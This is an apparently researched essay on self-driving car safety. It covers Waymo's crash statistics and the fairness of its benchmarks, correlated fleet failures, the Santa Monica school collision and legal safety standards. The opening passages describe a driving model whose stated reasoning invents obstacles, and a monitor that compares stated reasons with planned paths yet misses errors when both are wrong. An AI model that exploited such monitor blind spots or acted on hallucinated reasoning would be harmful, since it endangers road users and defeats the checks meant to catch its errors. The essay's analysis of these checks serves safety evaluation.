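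A strong link between the reasoning text and the car's actions isn't always good for safety, because false reasoning then causes driving errors. On another simulated route, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning referred to speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and the car got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

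*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that compares the model's stated reason with its planned path during the drive. The comparison is difficult because a reason such as "yield to the van" depends on the scene, while the path is only a list of positions. A mismatch could be a useful warning. But if the model describes a loading school bus as parked and then plans to drive past it, the reason and the path agree, so the monitor misses the error.

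### General knowledge or checkable parts

Companies disagree about which of these backups matter most. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. One argument for this approach is that rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw. A rule against crossing a solid line, for example, might leave a car stuck behind a fallen tree. A general model may have learned from text and pictures what trees, fires and floods are, and could respond sensibly to a scene that nobody wrote a rule for. Engineers can also improve an end-to-end system as a whole, without having to fix the connections between many separate parts.

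Thirumalai replies that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't refresh the page and try again. Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. If nobody can inspect a system's parts, the evidence for its safety has to come almost entirely from testing, which is weakest for rare events. If engineers can check one of the parts, they can at least establish that the car will never carry out certain bad plans, as long as that part has a correct description of the scene.

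Current evidence gives only modest support to the hope that general knowledge will help catch these errors. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if something changed. For example, a green light ahead matters now, a pedestrian at the kerb could soon matter, and a parked car off to the side may not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 46 percent for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

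Adapting a general model to driving made it worse at these questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. Some of the knowledge that was supposed to help in rare scenes therefore seems to disappear or become harder to use. The wide range suggests that better training can avoid much of the loss.

Models that gave better answers also didn't tend to plan better paths. When Chembu and colleagues described a change to the scene, most models either overreacted or planned almost the same path as before. With so few models, only a strong relationship between answers and paths would have been detectable, so a weaker one may exist. The models were also ones that outside researchers could test, and the companies' own systems may be better.

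The two sides are already close in practice, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes end-to-end models as components within a larger system that engineers can validate. The two sides still disagree, mostly about which components should surround the learned planner and whether those components should be able to overrule it.

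The case for adding checks around the learned planner is stronger, because a limit on following distance or on leaving the road can catch a gross error without interpreting the whole scene. Waymo calls its checking layer a "hard backstop", which suggests more protection than this argument supports. The layer is itself AI-based, so part of the problem of trusting a network remains. Waymo's safety record doesn't isolate the layer's contribution, because the planner, sensors, map and layer work together on every driverless mile. Measuring that contribution would require Waymo to publish how often the layer blocks a path, how often the blocked path would have caused harm, and how many harmful paths the layer lets through.

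## Whether a good average safety record is enough

No backup catches every bad plan, so driverless cars will go on making some errors that a competent person would not. The usual argument for putting up with these errors is that the cars still hurt fewer people than human drivers do. It has four premises:

1. Driverless cars crash less often per mile than human drivers.
2. The comparison is fair.
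3. The record will hold for the next software release, city and type of road.
4. What matters is the total amount of harm, and not who suffers it or how strange the error was.

If all four are true, a city that keeps driverless cars out because of their odd mistakes will have more injuries as a result. In practice, the argument is about Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

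### Crashes per mile

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the company's latest headline figure in September. The figure covers 271.3 million driverless miles on ordinary streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the other counts below are calculated from those.

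| Crashes that caused | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag to deploy | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |

The intervals are approximate because they were calculated as if Waymo's crashes were independent and the human rate were known exactly. Three serious crashes are too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely, but luck can't plausibly explain the gap between three and 58.

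The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

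The IIHS researchers made their own judgments but relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the descriptions of its crashes. Their sample was also too small for some questions. Waymo's estimated rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the estimate came from three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher. Waymo's larger and more recent data show 86 percent fewer crashes that injured a cyclist.

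### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo has to report nearly all its crashes, but human drivers don't report all of theirs. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury figure in this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

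The adjustment for location matters more. Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. In San Francisco this produces a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 across the San Francisco urban area, and allowing for unreported crashes raises that only to about 1.9. Against 1.9, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent lower, compared with the 90 percent Waymo reports. The two benchmarks also differ in the years and exact areas they cover. Weighting by location is reasonable, because driving in a city centre is riskier per mile than driving in the suburbs, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on how the weighting is done.

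Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly severe crashes of several companies' driverless cars with those of human drivers. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44 percent, so the empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion when every car was occupied, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to about 72 percent. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

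Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it "does not mean" a deployment is safe, because it reflects how people drive on average rather than how well a person could drive. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. If these drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be about 90 percent for serious crashes and 64 percent for all injury crashes.

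Insurance data offer a partial test of whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In that study, its cars led to 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models.

None of these adjustments comes close to eliminating the difference. Waymo's cars probably injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same streets, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 95 percent.

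### Whether the record carries over

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 crashes per million miles across all five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. This is fairly good evidence of how safe the cars would be in another large, warm American city, but weaker evidence for Boston in winter, since none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

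The published comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles there. The 95 percent figure therefore doesn't directly support letting its cars back onto the California freeways the state has barred them from. It also doesn't apply to Tesla or Zoox, which use different software and sensors.

Insurers face the same problem when a fleet moves somewhere new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how to price that risk. In the standard actuarial approach, the estimated crash rate is a weighted average,

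Z × (the fleet's rate in the new place) + (1 − Z) × (a cautious starting rate), with Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of miles driven in the new place, and k reflects how much that place is expected to resemble the old ones. Suppose an insurer starts from the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and sets k at 5 million. If the fleet's rate in the new city is 0.67, the estimate is 3.25 after a million miles and 1.29 after 20 million. An insurer who thought the old record highly relevant would start from a lower rate, but the insurer has to judge that relevance because it can't be calculated from the average.

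A steady average can also hide a new fault. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars more likely to pass stopped school buses, but the company knew of no resulting collisions, so the crash rate didn't reveal the change. The safety record can be used to predict fairly well how many people the next release will injure on familiar roads, but it is poorly suited to predicting which new errors that release will introduce.

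### One flaw in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Driverless cars share software, so a flaw in one is usually present in all of them. The number of crashes can then vary far more, even if the average stays the same.

Suppose each of N cars has a probability p of crashing on a given day, and r is the correlation between any two cars. The variance of the daily total is

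Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

With 4,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 between their crashes makes the variance of the daily total 41 times as large as it would be for independent drivers. Suppose each car has a one in 4,000 chance of crashing on a given day. Independent drivers would have about one crash a day, and more than five on the same day about once in five years. In the extreme case, cars that always failed together would have 4,000 crashes in one day about once in 11 years, and none on other days. Both groups average one crash a day, but no city has enough ambulances for 4,000 crashes in one day.

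Correlated failures also make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. The fleet whose cars all fail at once has a 40 percent chance of going ten years without a crash, and its average looks perfect until the first crash.

Real fleets are far from that extreme because most shared flaws appear only in particular situations. For example, most of Waymo's fleet had the school bus fault, but the cars passed buses one at a time, in different places. One update can also remove a shared flaw from every car. The danger is greatest when something triggers a flaw in many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did and a faulty update could. Miles driven on ordinary days provide little evidence about such events.

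### Who bears the risk

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, including five children getting on or off school buses, and driverless cars would injure 180, including ten such children. Total injuries would fall by 82 percent, but injuries to these children would double. Someone who cares only about the total should accept the exchange. A parent whose child rides a school bus might reasonably object that other people get the benefit.

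The parent's objection is weaker if the same children are safer overall. They also cross streets and ride in cars, and a large enough fall in those risks would outweigh the extra danger at the bus. A change that lowers everyone's total risk is much easier to justify than one that puts some people in more danger to make others safer.

Waymo's data suggest that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all benefit, with reductions of 82 to 93 percent in crashes that injure them. But Waymo doesn't break the pedestrian figure down by age, and it has no category for road workers or emergency crews. Children on foot have probably benefited too, since seven injury crashes of any kind leave little room for a hidden increase. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether crews on freeways have benefited, because the comparison excludes freeways.

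Some of the burden may not appear as injuries. Education Week (2026) reports that a school district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop. If a bus driver's extra care prevents a collision, Waymo's safety record benefits from the driver's work.

### Harm that crash counts leave out

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman says the available data suggest that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses. He doesn't show the calculation, and he is presumably comparing violations, since Waymo has reported no collisions. The lack of collisions doesn't offer much reassurance. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of a collision in the 24 violations that Austin's school district had counted by January 2026.

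Counting violations gives a much earlier warning of a rare and deadly error than counting crashes does. A near miss matters only because it might have been a hit, so a long enough crash record will eventually include its effects, but the first crash recorded may be one that kills a child.

Some harm never enters the safety record, no matter how many miles the record covers. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone runs into one of its stopped cars, but not cases in which a patient gets worse because a stopped car delayed the ambulance. There is no published estimate of that harm. It would have to be very large to cancel out hundreds of avoided injury crashes, but it falls on people who never chose to use a robotaxi.

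### Errors that other people can't anticipate

Drivers and pedestrians avoid many crashes by guessing what a car will do next. If a driverless car brakes for a danger that nobody else can see, the driver behind may hit it. One would therefore expect driverless cars to have more rear-end collisions than usual.

Waymo's cars don't seem to be rear-ended more often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often per mile, with an interval from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. At least for Waymo's cars in 2021 to 2024, this is hard to reconcile with Missy Cummings's estimate that self-driving cars in general have about twice as many rear-end collisions. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is much smaller for rear-end crashes (48 percent) than for crashes at junctions (96 percent), so the cars' strange behaviour may still cause some crashes.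 But a smaller reduction would be expected anyway, because a car can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind.

Jang found one pattern that does look unusual. In sideswipes between a driverless car and another vehicle going the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars in the same position. Other drivers may be misjudging cars that stop where a person would keep moving. The driverless cars might equally have stopped because they detected the other vehicle coming, and the crash reports don't show which explanation is right.

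### What delay costs

Waiting for better software also leads to injuries, because people drive in the meantime. Suppose Waymo had suspended its whole service for six months when it was driving 4 million miles a week, and people had driven those 104 million miles instead. On Waymo's figures, there would have been about 21 more crashes causing serious injury or death and 320 more injury crashes overall. The first figure roughly matches Waymo's estimate that it prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days.

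Even if the pause had led to software that never caused another serious crash, making up for the loss would have taken about nine years at the same weekly mileage, or just under two years at five times that mileage. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing a slightly safer car early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

The estimate of 21 is probably too high. Robotaxis drive many miles empty, and some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. If people had driven only half the miles, the pause would have caused about 10 more serious crashes. The benchmark could also be too high, as in San Francisco.

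A strange error can itself delay the deployment of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, one involving Uber and one involving Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Koopman thinks the first death that is clearly Waymo's fault could threaten the company and perhaps the whole industry. If such a death stopped Waymo for five years when it was driving a billion miles a year, it would fail to prevent about 1,000 serious crashes. A six-month pause would then be justified if it reduced the chance of that outcome by just over 2 percentage points, but nobody knows whether it would.

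Companies can usually restrict a driverless service without shutting it down. Keeping the cars away from loading school buses might remove 2 percent of their miles. Over six months, that would lead to about 0.4 more serious crashes than full service, or a smaller increase if the cars took another route. Preventing crashes sooner is therefore a strong argument against banning driverless cars, but a weak one against narrow restrictions on what they do badly.

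### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV. The empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

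Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Its model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, that collision would have had about five times as much energy. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its driving system.

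The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed, but the claim is plausible. With hard braking, the car would need to respond only about 0.3 seconds sooner than a human driver to hit at 6 mph instead of 14 mph.

Koopman objects that the model starts when the child appears, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the queue, the children and the time of day. He describes a child stepping out between cars near a school as "a Friday at school dropoff", not an exotic event. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

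Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed matters. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b over a distance d slows from v₀ to v₁, where

v₁² = v₀² − 2bd.

For the Waymo car, 2bd was 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that began braking at the same point would have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the speed limit in the area it had just left, the Waymo car would probably not have hit her. For the human in Waymo's model, 2bd is 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver could have stopped in time only from 9.6 mph or less. The true maximum speeds are slightly higher, because a slower car covers less ground before it starts to brake.

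Waymo and Koopman can therefore both be right. The car probably reacted better than a person would have at 17 mph, and a slower approach would probably have prevented the collision. The real disagreement is over whether a careful person would have been driving at 10 mph or 17, which Waymo's model doesn't address. Cummings asked Waymo to release the video, which would help settle this question. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

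The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's safety record, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. That comparison is a good reason not to take all the cars off the road because of one collision, but it doesn't help decide whether they should slow down more near schools.

### Legal tests of acceptable safety

American safety law focuses mainly on defects. A manufacturer has to recall vehicles with a fault that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicles are safe on average. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 cars with the same system. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) explains that the questions in a private lawsuit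 would be whether Waymo had acted as a reasonable business would and whether its product was defective.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer overall. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, says this is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The government decided against proposing a stricter standard, partly because nobody could define one and partly because delay would postpone the safety benefits. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for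 automated vehicles*.

The United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, audited safety management and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, explains that manufacturers must present a safety case rather than pass or fail on a single number. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the British paper, published a week before the vote, expected early 2027. The dates may differ because the forum adopted two separate regulations, as FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) reports.

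| Law | Test | Weight of a good average record |
|---|---|---|
| US defect recall | No fault that poses an unreasonable risk | Doesn't excuse a specific fault |
| British Act | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Supports the claim of safer roads, but doesn't establish careful driving |
| UN rules | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful driver | One piece of evidence in the safety case |

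Under all three standards, Waymo would still have to answer questions about Santa Monica, even if every figure on its safety page is correct. The British standard fits the dispute best because its test includes anticipating hazards.

### How people judge a machine's errors

Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

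British research suggests that people want more than a better average safety record, though not perfection. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* includes research from six government workshops on the proposed "careful and competent" standard. Participants gave the standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was stricter than average. They tended to describe safe driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents favoured the standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they thought it too low and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

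These findings concern what people demand before a crash, so they don't show that people judge the same mistake more harshly when a machine makes it. Testing that would require an experiment in which people judge crashes that are identical except for the driver. The public reaction to the Uber and Cruise crashes suggests that people may judge machines more harshly, but both companies had behaved badly in ways that would have angered people whoever was driving.

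It can also be reasonable to react more harshly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. When a driverless car passes a loading school bus, parents learn how thousands of cars may behave, including some that may be on their street the next morning, rather than how one driver behaves. This reason no longer holds once the company has shown that it has fixed the fault.

Koopman argues that to win public acceptance, companies have to show that their cars did better than a human driver would have in each crash, not only on average. That standard is too strict for deciding whether to allow the cars, since a fleet that prevented 55 serious crashes and caused one strange one would fail it. It is more convincing as a prediction about the public. According to the British consultation paper, the consultancy DG Cities found that messages about a driverless car's own safety features worked better than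 messages about human error.
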